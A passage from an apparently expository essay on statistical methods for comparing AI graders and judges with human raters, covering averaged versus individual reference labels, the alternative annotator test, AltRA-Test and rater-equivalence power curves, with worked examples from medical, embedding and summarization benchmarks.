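Macro F1 is a good choice here because it scores a grader low if it always gives the same answer. Physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with a physician 77% of the time, almost as often as two physicians agree with each other (about 78%). But that grader's macro F1 would be only 0.44.

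Low noise alone could still explain the models' lead. Suppose physicians split 75–25 on 59% of the cases and all agree on the rest. Two physicians would then disagree 22% of the time, as they do in the data. Suppose also that 77% of verdicts were "met" and that the popular verdict was "met" equally often in both kinds of case. A grader that always gave the popular verdict would then have a macro F1 of about 0.74, and a physician would have about 0.69. The difference is larger than GPT-4.1's actual lead of 0.037.

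Much of the physicians' disagreement is hard to trace to a cause. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer cases might therefore shrink a low-noise grader's advantage, but probably not by much, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement.

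Two graders with similar agreement scores can also give very different results. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 59.9% on HealthBench when Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues graded its answers with Gemma, compared with 53.0% in OpenAI's report, which used GPT-4.1. On the harder questions, the scores were 34.4% and 22.8%. Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the 34 general criteria that the physicians' verdicts cover, but more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation. A grader's agreement with physicians on the general criteria is therefore weak evidence about its grading on the rest.

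### Adjudicated medical labels

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, doesn't keep the original's fair comparison. Two physicians judged whether chatbot answers met each criterion, and a group that included other physicians settled their disagreements. All nine automated graders matched the settled labels better than the two physicians matched each other.

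| Comparison | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best grader (Qwen3.8-27B) with the settled label | 0.851 |
| Weakest grader (GPT-6.1-Sol) with the settled label | 0.795 |
| One physician with the other | 0.756 |
| Physician A with the settled label | 0.858 |
| Physician B with the settled label | 0.898 |

The physicians' 0.756 is too low a standard for the graders, for the same reason as in the essay competition. Hisada and colleagues acknowledge that settling disagreements removed some individual variation.

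The last two rows have the opposite problem, self-inclusion. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria. When they disagreed, the adjudicators' label had to match one of them, so on average each physician matched it on half of the remaining 24.4%. The total is 87.8%, the same as the average of 0.858 and 0.898, and it would not have changed if the disagreements had been settled by coin flip.

A fair human score would come from a new physician. If the adjudicators behaved like one more independent physician, the settled label would be a majority vote of three, and the new physician would match it between 76% and 82% of the time, depending on how evenly the disagreement was spread over the criteria. F1 and percentage agreement are nearly the same here because "met" and "not met" are about equally common. The best grader's lead would shrink from almost 10 points to between 3 and 9. If careful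 adjudication made the label steadier than a majority vote of three, the lead could disappear.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids self-inclusion by scoring each of three senior physicians against a label from the other two. A fourth physician decides the label when those two disagree.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues show how much the choice of human baseline can matter. Clinicians compared pairs of chatbot answers, and a Gemma judge agreed with their most common choice with a kappa of 0.361. Two clinicians agreed with each other at 0.223, but a clinician scored against the most common choice of the others reached 0.309. Scoring clinicians this second way, as the judge was scored, cut the judge's lead from 0.138 to 0.052.

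### Text embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested people and 13 embedding models on 26 tasks from 16 datasets, some of which cover several languages. People averaged 77.6% and the best model, Jasper, averaged 80.1%. The people tested were co-authors of the study, two for each English task and one for each task in another language.

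The average combines four kinds of task, and people rate something on a scale only in the similarity tasks. The averages for each kind, calculated from the published results, show where Jasper's lead came from.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | People | Jasper | Share of Jasper's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 6 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 6% |
| Classifying texts | 7 | 79.1 | 80.3 | 13% |
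| Sorting texts into groups | 7 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 29% |
| Finding relevant documents | 6 | 88.3 | 93.9 | 51% |

An averaged similarity score therefore can't explain the overall result. Without the similarity tasks, Jasper's lead would grow from 2.5 points to about 3.

Noise averaging probably does matter within the English similarity tasks. Such datasets usually average several people's ratings, but El Assadi and colleagues don't describe how their reference scores were made. Their results give some indication, so the next table compares their rank correlations with the additive model's prediction for one person scored against the mean of a large group.

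| Dataset | Two people | One person with group mean (predicted) | People with reference | Jasper with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK-R | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| STS12 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| STSBenchmark | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| STS22, English | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

On STSBenchmark, people's ratings correlated at 0.80 with the reference scores but at only 0.58 with each other. If the reference scores had come from one more person, the correlation with them would have been about 0.58, or 0.65 if the researchers had averaged the two raters' scores. The reference scores must therefore be less noisy than one person's ratings, as an average would be. SICK-R and STS12 show the same pattern, but STS22 doesn't. These estimates are rough because each dataset had only 30 to 50 sentence pairs.

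The Arabic similarity task is better evidence about ability. One person's ratings correlated with the reference at 0.68, and the best model's at 0.41. The person did better despite the noise in a single set of ratings, although with 30 pairs the true correlation could be much lower than 0.68.

In the emotion task, label errors seem to be a bigger problem than averaging. The two raters chose the same emotion for 52% of the texts but matched the reference only 46% of the time. For example, the reference label is "joy" for a text about someone who feels cheated because a partner spends hours a day gaming. The model Jasper scored 75% on this task. The 87.1% that the paper's discussion gives for the best model is Jasper's average over all the English classification tasks. El Assadi and colleagues think models win such tasks by reproducing consistent labeling habits, which is plausible when people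 agree with each other more than with the label.

They also claim that models do best, relative to people, where people agree least. The search tasks are an important exception. Raters agreed well on them, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.85, yet these tasks produced half of Jasper's lead. The answer format may have contributed to that lead. The score is higher when the most relevant documents come first, but people could only mark each document as relevant or not, so they had no way to rank a clearly relevant document above a doubtful one.

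It's also unclear how the study combined the answers of its two English raters. On tweet sentiment, they agreed on 28 of 45 tweets. Their average accuracy could have been at most 81.1%, which would require both to be right whenever they agreed and one to be right whenever they disagreed. The reported human score is 84.4%, so it can't be the average of their two scores. If the researchers combined the answers before scoring them, the human score also got some of the benefit of averaging.

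### Where averaging affects the result

The artifact does not arise in the translation study, which uses a single rating as the reference, or in HealthBench's check of its grader, which uses individual physicians. Low noise may still help the machines in both. The artifact does arise in the Japanese adaptation, which compares graders with a combined label but physicians with each other.

The effect of averaging on the embedding study as a whole is unknown. It probably lowered people's scores relative to the models' in at least three English similarity tasks, but measuring the effect there would require the number of ratings averaged into each reference label and each human rater's separate score.

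## Tests that leave one rater out

Several of the studies discussed so far scored a model against a combined label but scored people against each other. The alternative annotator test avoids this mismatch by scoring the model and a held-out person against the same remaining raters. Calderon and colleagues designed it to decide when a language model may replace human raters.

### How the test works

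1. Take a random sample of items that at least three people have rated, and set one rater aside. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
2. On each item, score the model against the remaining raters. For categories, the score is the share of them who chose the same label. For numbers, it is the square root of the average squared distance from their ratings, where smaller is better. Score the held-out rater against the same people in the same way.
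3. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.20 when the raters are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.10 when they are crowdworkers.
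5. Repeat this for every rater, then correct for the number of tests, since more tests mean more chances of a lucky win. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction keeps the expected share of false wins among all declared wins at 5% or less.
6. Count the raters the model has beaten. It passes if it beat at least half of them.

Because of the allowance, a model can "beat" a rater while doing slightly worse. Suppose a model is closer to the remaining raters on 20 of 100 items, an expert is closer on 25, and the other 55 are ties. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 75% and the expert's is 80%. With an allowance of 20 points, the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.014. If the other two experts had the same results, the model would count as beating all three, but with an allowance of 10 points it would beat none.

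An allowance of zero makes the test a strict version of the median-human claim, because the model must do significantly better than at least half of the raters. Calderon and colleagues recommend a zero allowance for studies that aim to show that a model outperforms people on questions with known answers. In their example, a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the people's average of 60 but outscores only one of them.

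### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024: two versions each of Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, and the small open models Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. The open models couldn't process images, so the two image tasks used only the other four. The last column of the table gives the best model's advantage score, which is the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the held-out rater, averaged over raters.

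| Dataset and task | Raters per item | Allowance | Models that passed | Best advantage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX: how two words are related | 5.6 | 0.10 | 2 of 6 | 0.74 |
| LGBTeen: support in replies to queer teenagers | 2.9 | 0.20 | 2 of 6 | 0.77 |
| MT-Bench: which of two chatbots did better | 2.1 | 0.20 | 0 of 6 | 0.77 |
| Framing: how news articles frame climate change | 3.0 | 0.15 | 5 of 6 | 0.92 |
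| CEBaB-A: opinions of a restaurant's food, service and so on | 4.0 | 0.10 | 5 of 6 | 0.94 |
| CEBaB-S: star ratings of restaurants | 3.1 | 0.10 | 6 of 6 | 0.90 |
| SummEval: quality of summaries | 3.0 | 0.20 | 0 of 6 | 0.62 |
| 10K Prompts: quality of prompts | 2.3 | 0.15 | 2 of 6 | 0.80 |
| Lesion: features of skin lesions in photos | 6.0 | 0.15 | 2 of 4 | 0.81 |
| KiloGram: descriptions of abstract shapes | 7.3 | 0.10 | 1 of 4 | 0.61 |

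Models passed in 25 of the 56 cases, but the results depended heavily on the allowance. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four of the models. With an allowance below 0.05, all four failed on every dataset except the star ratings. Above 0.3, they passed on almost every dataset except SummEval. Most of the passes therefore show that a model was good enough for its price, and few show that it rated better than people.

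No model passed on MT-Bench, although Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people there slightly more often than people agreed with one another. GPT-4o's advantage score was 0.77, the same as on LGBTeen, where it passed. It may have failed on MT-Bench partly because there was too little data. Each MT-Bench rater had judged only about 82 items, compared with 640 in LGBTeen, and most items had just two raters, so removing one left a single person as the reference. The failure is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o judged the chatbots worse than people did.

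A result for a whole dataset can also combine very different results for its parts. In the skin lesion photos, all four models passed at counting colors and looking for a bluish glow, but none passed at judging asymmetry or irregular borders.

Trying many models and prompts makes a pass easier to get. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports using the test on students' answers in economics and medicine, with about 56 combinations of model and prompt for each of 103 grading criteria. At least one combination passed on 90 of the criteria, but only 42% of the 5,787 attempts passed. The correction in step 5 accounts for the number of raters but not the number of models tried, so researchers who pick the best combination should test it again on new items.

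### The ideal judge is an average

Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge can match or beat every held-out rater on every item by giving the mean of all the raters' scores, or their majority vote when the labels are categories.

For numerical ratings, a rating's average squared distance from the remaining raters equals its squared distance from their mean plus the variance of their ratings. That variance is the same for the model and the held-out person, so whichever is closer to the mean wins the item. The winner is therefore the same as if both were scored against the averaged label, even though the test scores them against individual raters.

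Suppose three people rate an item 1, 2 and 5. Their mean is 2.67, and a judge gives exactly that.

| Held-out rating | Mean of the other two | Rater's distance | Judge's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.50 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.50 | 1.17 |

The judge's distance is always 1/n of the rater's, where n is the number of raters, so with three raters it is a third. The judge therefore wins unless the rater gave the mean, in which case they tie.

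When the labels are categories, a held-out rater who chose the majority label ties with the judge. A rater who chose another label loses to the judge, because holding that rater out removes a vote for their label and leaves the majority's count unchanged.

The theorem shows that a model scores better on the test by resembling an average of people than by resembling one person. A model that imitated one typical rater perfectly, including that rater's mistakes, would win only about half of the items that weren't ties. The test fixes the mismatch in references, but it still compares a model that may have very little noise with one person's single rating.

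Unlike a real model, the ideal judge also has access to the ratings it will be scored against. Under the additive model, with bell-shaped and unrounded scores, a model that predicted the whole group's mean perfectly would be closer than the held-out person on about 70% of items with three raters and 81% with ten. With three raters whose scores correlate at only 0.2, even a constant predictor would be closer on about 62% of items. On a sample of 100 items, that predictor would usually pass with the allowance for crowdworkers.

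Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting how well the raters agree and, when agreement is poor, using a smaller allowance and more items. This is good advice, but a smaller allowance doesn't remove the constant predictor's advantage, and more items make that advantage easier to detect.

The test also treats the model as an alternative to one more rater, not to the average of a whole panel.

### High scores for a judge that hardly distinguishes summaries

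In SummEval, three experts rated 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on four aspects. Mistral had a higher advantage score than GPT-4o on this dataset, 0.62 against 0.48, even though its ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.12, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o.

| Aspect | Share of experts' ratings that were 5 | Mistral: correlation | Mistral: advantage score | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: advantage score |
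|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 25% | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Consistency with the article | 89% | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Fluency | 88% | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Relevance | 22% | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Calderon and colleagues trace the anomaly to the ratings for consistency. The experts gave a 5 89% of the time and Mistral did so 97% of the time, so Mistral usually matched them without telling the summaries apart. GPT-4o gave a 5 only 34% of the time, and its most common rating was a 4. It distinguished the summaries much better but rated many of them too low.

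Fluency also contributed, although Mistral mostly gave it 4s rather than the experts' most common score. GPT-4o scored fluency even more harshly, giving a 5 only 3% of the time.

Calderon and colleagues see some merit in Mistral's high score, because correlation ignores whether a judge uses the scale as the raters do, which matters to someone who needs the scores themselves. Someone looking for summaries that misreport the article would be better off with GPT-4o, whose ratings could be shifted upward afterward. Showing the models four rated examples had an effect similar to that shift. GPT-4o mini's share of 5s for consistency rose from 31% to 84%, and it then usually passed the test on SummEval in samples of 100 items.

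On the other datasets, the advantage score ranked the models much as accuracy or correlation did. But Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the underlying flaw: a judge that always gave consistency a 5 would pass, because at least 89% of its comparisons would be ties.

Calderon and colleagues propose weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is among the remaining raters. The rare low ratings then count as much in total as the many 5s, so always answering 5 no longer works. However, the weighting makes the result less precise. In a sample of 100 summaries with the experts' mix of ratings, about two would have a majority label of 1 and two a label of 3, and those four summaries would carry half of the total weight. Their formula gives an effective sample size of about 14. A team with skewed labels therefore needs far more than 100 items, or a sample chosen to include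 more items with rare labels.

### When most comparisons are ties

Ties also make the advantage score hard to interpret. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label 6,232 statements from online political discussions as opposing a proposal, supporting it or neutral. Four graduate students checked the labels by independently labeling 40 statements. For each statement, the team held out each student in turn and recorded whether that student or GPT-4o was closer to the mean of the other three, which gave 160 comparisons.

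GPT-4o was closer in 36 comparisons (22.5%), the held-out student was closer in 10 (6.2%), and the other 114 were ties. The paper's main text reports that the model matched or exceeded the student 94% of the time, a figure that includes the ties. By the same measure, the student matched or exceeded the model 78% of the time, and two equally good judges with this many ties would each score 86%.

GPT-4o's lead is still real. Its average distance was smaller than the students' on 21 of the 40 statements and larger on 4, which is unlikely to be chance. The published counts are also enough to run the alternative annotator test. With no allowance, GPT-4o significantly beats two of the four students, the minimum needed to pass.

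The large number of ties comes mostly from the three-point scale. All four students agreed on 15 statements, and three of the four agreed on another 11. A judge that always gave the students' most common label could have won at most 39 comparisons, and GPT-4o's 36 wins are close to that limit.

GPT-4o may have achieved this partly by often answering "neutral". If three students label a statement "oppose" and one labels it "support", "neutral" is closer than each student's label to the mean of the other three, although no student chose it. Goyal and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o answered "neutral", so the size of this effect is unknown.

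Some teams have little choice but to rely on the advantage score, because the t-tests need many ratings from each person. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes an evaluation in which 288 raters each judged only 10 pairs. This was too little data for the individual t-tests to be useful, so the team focused on the advantage score. Reporting the raters' share of wins and ties next to the model's would make that score much easier to interpret.

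### Testing whether a model blends in

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) instead test whether a model is statistically indistinguishable from the people on a panel. They call this a Statistical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a person's.

The test first measures the panel's agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement. It then replaces each person's ratings in turn with the model's, leaving everyone else's unchanged, and recalculates alpha each time. The model passes if the average of these new alphas is close enough to the original, so it fails if it raises or lowers agreement too much.

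This rule makes sense if the aim is to reproduce how people vary, because an unusually consistent model would make opinion look more uniform than it is. But if the aim is to estimate the group's average, the rule can reject a model for being more accurate than a person.

He and colleagues ran the test with GPT-4o mini on two datasets. With 19 people's film ratings, alpha was 0.199 before and after the swaps, and the model passed (p = 0.004). With 43 people's ratings of how truthful political statements were, alpha rose only from 0.098 to 0.100, yet the model failed (p = 0.155).

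The team suggests that fact-checking requires knowledge and judgment that the model imitates less well than taste in films. There is little support for this in the results, since average agreement didn't fall. Replacing one of 43 people changes alpha very little, whatever the replacement is. Even random labels lowered it only to 0.090, and they came slightly closer to passing than GPT-4o mini did (p = 0.092). The test couldn't establish equivalence with these data, but that doesn't show that the model stood out.

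Another weakness is the limit on how much alpha may change, which He and colleagues set to a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people. If the two groups happen to have almost the same alpha, the limit is close to zero and hardly any model can pass. For the political statements, the limit averaged 0.034, with a standard deviation of 0.030 across runs.

### Swapping one rating per item

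Both tests require a record of who gave each rating, and the same people must have rated many of the same items. Crowdsourced datasets often don't meet these conditions. In November, Omar, Dror and colleagues introduced AltRA-Test (*ALTRA-TEST*, 2026), which needs only three or more ratings per item, from anyone. The team includes all three people who devised the alternative annotator test.

The procedure draws a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and picks three human ratings for each. It then makes a copy in which the model's rating replaces one of the three, and calculates alpha for both versions. It repeats this 300 times. The model passes if the replacement lowers alpha by no more than a small margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

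The margin is a tenth of the human raters' disagreement, defined as 1 minus their alpha. If their alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.56. If their alpha is 0.90, the margin is 0.01.

When the model replaces one of three raters, two of the three pairs include the model. AltRA-Test therefore mainly compares the model's agreement with one person to the agreement between two people. The test doesn't use an averaged label, but low noise still helps the model. Under the additive model, if two people correlate at 0.25, a perfect predictor of the group's mean would correlate at 0.50 with either of them.

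Alpha removes the reward for always giving the most common label. Suppose the raters use the scale as the SummEval experts did for consistency, giving 5s in 89% of cases, and their alpha is 0.60 when the scores are treated as unordered categories. Replacing one rater with a judge that always answers 5 would cut alpha to about 0.28, so the judge would fail. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random never passed when people's alpha was above 0.1. They recommend using the test only when people's alpha is at least 0.2.

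The three tests answer different questions:

| Test | Question it answers | Can a model fail by raising agreement? | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative annotator test | Is the model nearly as close to the other raters as at least half of the individual raters are, or closer? | No | At least three raters, with 50 to 100 items |
| He and colleagues | Does agreement stay about the same when the model takes a person's place? | Yes | Two separate groups of raters and at least 80 items |
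| AltRA-Test | Does agreement stay nearly as high, or rise, when the model supplies one rating per item? | No | Three ratings per item from anyone, with about 100 items |

The same models can pass or fail depending on what the test checks. Omar and colleagues simulated models that were less noisy than the human raters, and 98.4% of these models passed AltRA-Test. When the researchers added the condition that agreement must not rise by more than the margin, only 3.0% passed.

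These simulations define quality as low noise. Every item has a true label, every rater sometimes replaces it with a random one, and a "better" model does so less often. In most of these simulations, AltRA-Test also accepted more of the better models than the two older tests did at the same rate of false passes. This is good evidence for tasks with a right answer, but the simulations can't show whether a more consistent model is a better judge when people hold different opinions.

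### AltRA-Test on real ratings

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every format, so there were 201 model-dataset pairs. Models passed in 71 of these (35%) with the default prompt, which told them to reason first. With the best prompt for each pair, they passed in 95 (47%). This second figure is somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used both to choose the prompt and to test it. The best single method, a majority vote over three prompts, passed in 83.

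Of the 71 passes, 49 raised the panel's agreement and 12 lowered it by an acceptable amount. On SummEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.60 to 0.65. Every model passed the test on star ratings of restaurants, but none passed it on the persuasiveness of arguments or the severity of hate speech.

A model can pass against a pooled panel and still fit some of its members poorly. In another simulation, with two groups who held different views, a model that followed the larger group could pass even when it was somewhat noisier than the raters, but a model that followed a much smaller group rarely passed, however closely it matched that group.

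The DICES safety ratings gave a mild real example. Four models, each using its best prompt, passed with the whole pool of 123 raters. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among the 22 Latino raters, and one also failed in two other groups. All the failures were narrow, and with so many tests, some may be due to chance.

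One dataset, CIFAR-10H, has known answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether a pass reflected accuracy. People correctly identified its small pictures of animals and vehicles 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Agreement is a good guide to accuracy on such pictures because people are usually right. If the raters and a model made the same mistakes, none of the three tests would detect them.

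## Counting how many human raters a model is worth

The tests in the previous section show whether a model can replace one rater, but not how many raters it is worth. A model that beats the median human might do as well as two people or twenty. Rater equivalence is the number of raters it takes to match the model. Earlier sections estimated it from correlations, using the additive model. Resnick and colleagues measure it directly by assembling panels from the ratings themselves. They credit economists with the similar idea of grading a theory of how people play games by the number of players one would have to observe to predict as well as the theory does.

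### The power curve

The procedure needs several ratings of every item.

1. Choose k raters at random and combine their labels on each item into one prediction.
2. Score those predictions against each of the remaining raters separately, and average the scores.
3. Repeat this for up to 200 different choices of k raters and average again.
4. Do the same for every panel size, from zero to one less than the number of ratings per item. Plotting the score against the panel size gives the power curve.
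5. Score the model against individual raters too, and find the panel size at which the curve reaches the model's score.

The panels and the model are scored against the same references, and no panel's own labels are included in the references used to score it. The mismatch in the essay competition can't arise here.

The worked example in *Survey Equivalence* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the paper, uses simulated data. People choose which they prefer of two pictures, one of a cat and one of a dog. In 70% of the pairs, 80% of people prefer the cat. In another 20%, only 10% do, and in the last 10% opinion splits evenly. An imaginary classifier usually picks the more popular picture. It predicts a 77% chance that a person will prefer the cat when it picks the cat, and a 32% chance when it picks the dog.

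The score is based on the logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to the label the rater chose, so it heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. The next table gives the improvement in bits over always predicting 63%, the overall share of votes for the cat. The figures for one rater, two raters and the classifier follow from the percentages above.

| Basis of the prediction | Information gained (bits) |
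|---|---|
| No raters | 0 |
| One rater | 0.08 |
| The classifier | 0.13 |
| Two raters | 0.14 |
| Nine raters | 0.22 |
| The exact share of people who prefer the cat | 0.25 |

In a simulated set of 1,000 pairs with ten ratings each, the classifier scored as well as a panel of 1.96 raters, with a 95% range of 1.63 to 2.54. A panel of 1.96 raters has two raters for 96% of the items and one for the rest. A panel of less than one rater has one rater for some items and uses the overall average for the others.

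### Averaging the scores instead of the labels

Step 2 scores predictions against one rater at a time, which Resnick and colleagues recommend for evaluating classifiers in general. For questions with no objectively right answer, they define a classifier's value as how well its answers agree with people's judgments, averaged over the population. Scoring the classifier against the label of one randomly chosen person for each item gives an unbiased estimate of this value, because the expected score is by definition the population average. Repeating this with more raters and averaging the scores reduces the estimate's variance without changing its expected value.

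A majority vote does shift it. Their counterexample is the earlier classifier that agrees with 60% of people but scores almost 100% against the majority of a very large panel.

The reversed rankings described earlier can occur with only three raters. Suppose 35% of the items would each be called positive by 90% of raters, and the other 65% by 30% of raters. "Always positive" then agrees with a random rater 51% of the time, and "always negative" 49%. Against the majority vote of three raters, "always positive" agrees 48% of the time and "always negative" 52%.

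In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) object to majority labels for a related reason. If the criteria are ambiguous or raters disagree on principle, many items may have no single correct rating to check a model against.

Numerical ratings are less of a problem. As shown earlier, scoring squared error against individual raters instead of their mean adds the same amount to everyone's error, so rater equivalence doesn't change.

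The advice to score against individuals depends on whether there is an objective answer and whether errors on obvious items matter more. A tumor is either there or not, and missing it harms the patient equally whether it was easy or hard to see. But the hospital may consider an obvious miss worse, since missing a tumor that 90% of radiologists would have caught could bring a lawsuit.

| Objective answer? | Do obvious errors cost more? | What to score against |
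|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Individual raters |
| Yes | Yes | Individual raters, as a practical choice |
| Yes | No | The true answers |

Some tasks can go in more than one row. A platform may hold that its rules determine whether any post is "dehumanizing", and that disagreement among raters only shows which posts are hard to judge. Or it may hold that a post is somewhat dehumanizing if 60% of raters think so and very dehumanizing if 90% do. The platform has to choose between these views before it evaluates a classifier, because it can't get the answer from the data. The next section covers a further problem with the last row, which arises when nobody has recorded the true answers.

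### Combining a panel's ratings well

The number of raters a model is worth also depends on how well the panel's ratings are combined. In the earlier example, the items' shared values have a variance of T = 1 and the raters' deviations have a variance of E = 2. The constant predictor, which gives every item the same score, has an expected squared error of 1. A plain average of k raters has an expected squared error of 2/k, so it takes two raters to match the constant predictor.

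But a panel can do better by moving its average toward the overall mean, just as a single rater could in that example. The best adjustment keeps k/(k + 2) of its distance from the overall mean, which is a third for one rater and half for two. This lowers the expected squared error to 2/(k + 2).

| Raters on the panel | Error of the plain average | Error after the best adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.00 |
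| 1 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

With no raters, the best guess is the overall mean, which is what the constant predictor gives. The constant predictor's rater equivalence therefore drops from two to zero.

The same correction applies to any model. If a model's squared error against the group mean is M, matching the model takes E/M raters with plain averaging, but only E/M − E/T with the best adjustment. Plain averaging overstates the model's worth by E/T raters, which equals (1 − ρ)/ρ. The excess is a quarter of a rater when ρ is 0.8 and nearly three when ρ is 0.26.

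This affects one of the stronger results in the toxicity section, Amin and colleagues' finding that a single model estimate was about as accurate as the plain average of three to five women's ratings. If the true percentages were spread evenly from 0 to 100, E/T would be 2, and the model would be worth only one to three well-combined ratings. The chatbot safety study's estimate that GPT-4 is worth 1.5 raters doesn't need this correction, because it comes from a correlation, which stays the same when scores move toward the middle.

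Resnick and colleagues give the same warning about labels, where a poor way of combining votes weakens the panel and so makes the classifier look strong. The simplest method predicts the share of votes each label received. After one vote for the cat, it predicts that everybody will prefer the cat. (They cap such predictions at 98% because the logarithm of zero is undefined.) The logarithmic score penalizes this overconfidence heavily.

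Their remedy, the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner, uses the other items in the dataset to estimate how often the next vote is for the cat after a given set of votes. In the simulated data, it would put the chance of a cat vote at about 63% with no votes, 75% after one vote for the cat, 78% after two, and 42% after one vote for the dog. Making such cautious predictions for labels is like pulling an average toward the overall mean.

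Resnick and colleagues prove that, given enough items, no other way of combining the same anonymous votes gets a better logarithmic score than this combiner. The expected logarithmic score is highest when a prediction equals the true probability given the available information, and the combiner's predictions approach that probability as the dataset grows. A stronger panel raises the power curve, so this combiner also gives the lowest rater equivalence.

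In the simulation, Resnick and colleagues found that the classifier was worth 1.96 raters with the Bayesian combiner, 6.32 with plain vote shares, and 4.31 with majority voting scored by simple agreement. The 4.31 is partly due to chance. With unlimited data it would be just under 3, but a fourth rater doesn't improve a majority vote, so a slightly lucky score is enough to put the classifier above 4.

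The lowest figure isn't always the most useful. A moderation team that decides by majority vote and won't adopt a Bayesian formula needs to know how a model compares with majority votes. The Bayesian figure measures how much information the model has about people's judgments, while the other figures partly measure how badly a panel uses the information it has.

### Three case studies

Resnick and colleagues applied the method to three older datasets. The table gives each classifier's rater equivalence under the logarithmic score and also includes the simulated example.

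| Classifier | Bayesian combiner | Plain vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs (simulated) | 1.96 | 6.32 |
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia, original probabilities | 4.24 | 9.49 |
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia, adjusted probabilities | 7.63 | 16.43 |
| Credibility of news events | 0.48 | not given |
| Reddit votes on pictures | 2.39 | 11.41 |

The Wikipedia classifier came from Jigsaw, a Google unit, and estimated the probability that a rater would call a comment a personal attack. Between 10 and 20 people had rated each comment. The classifier's value rose from 4.24 to 7.63 raters after Resnick and colleagues adjusted its probabilities to match how often raters saw an attack. The adjustment barely changed the ranking of the comments. The Bayesian combiner gives the panels well-adjusted probabilities, so the classifier should have them too. However, a team that uses the original probabilities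 gets a classifier worth only 4.24 raters.

The classifier's designers had found that it did better than groups of three raters and worse than groups of five. Resnick and colleagues, whose own estimate was 7.63 raters, attribute the difference to the designers' scoring against the majority of ten raters and using a sample with extra comments from blocked users. The choice of score may matter as much. One of the designers' scores was AUC, which measures only how well a classifier ranks comments. When Resnick and colleagues used AUC with individual raters as the reference, the classifier was worth 3.77 raters, within the designers' range of three to five.

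In the second case, 30 crowdworkers judged each of 1,377 news events from tweets about it. A classifier used the tweets' language to predict what share of the workers would call the event "certainly accurate". It was worth only 0.48 of a rater, although its published precision and recall, 50% to 75%, were much better than a simple baseline's. It hardly distinguished the events, since the actual shares at its four levels of confidence were 83.1%, 80.0%, 77.6% and 77.7%, compared with 79.7% overall.

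One rater didn't distinguish them well either. If the first rater called an event certainly accurate, the chance that another would do the same was 81.4%, and otherwise it was 73.1%. These rates imply that one rater's label provides about 0.005 bits of information. The classifier's score of 0.48 means that it provided about half of that very small amount. A high rater equivalence on such a task would be equally unimpressive, so researchers should also report the information gained.

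The third "classifier" was Reddit. Visitors to a website chose the picture they preferred from each pair, and Resnick and colleagues predicted they would choose the one with more net votes on Reddit. Although most pictures had hundreds or thousands of votes, knowing which one had more was worth only 2.39 raters. The votes are not independent, since Reddit shows popular pictures to more people, and the prediction ignored the size of the lead. With plain vote shares, panels of raters did worse than a coin flip until they had about nine members, so the same Reddit votes looked as good as 11.41 raters.

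### Panels of two and three

*Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-4 with small panels more simply. GPT-4 and eight research assistants rated 30 statements from online video discussions in the United States. They scored each from 1 to 5 on whether it gave examples, introduced new ideas, built on what others had said, and was likely to improve the discussion that followed.

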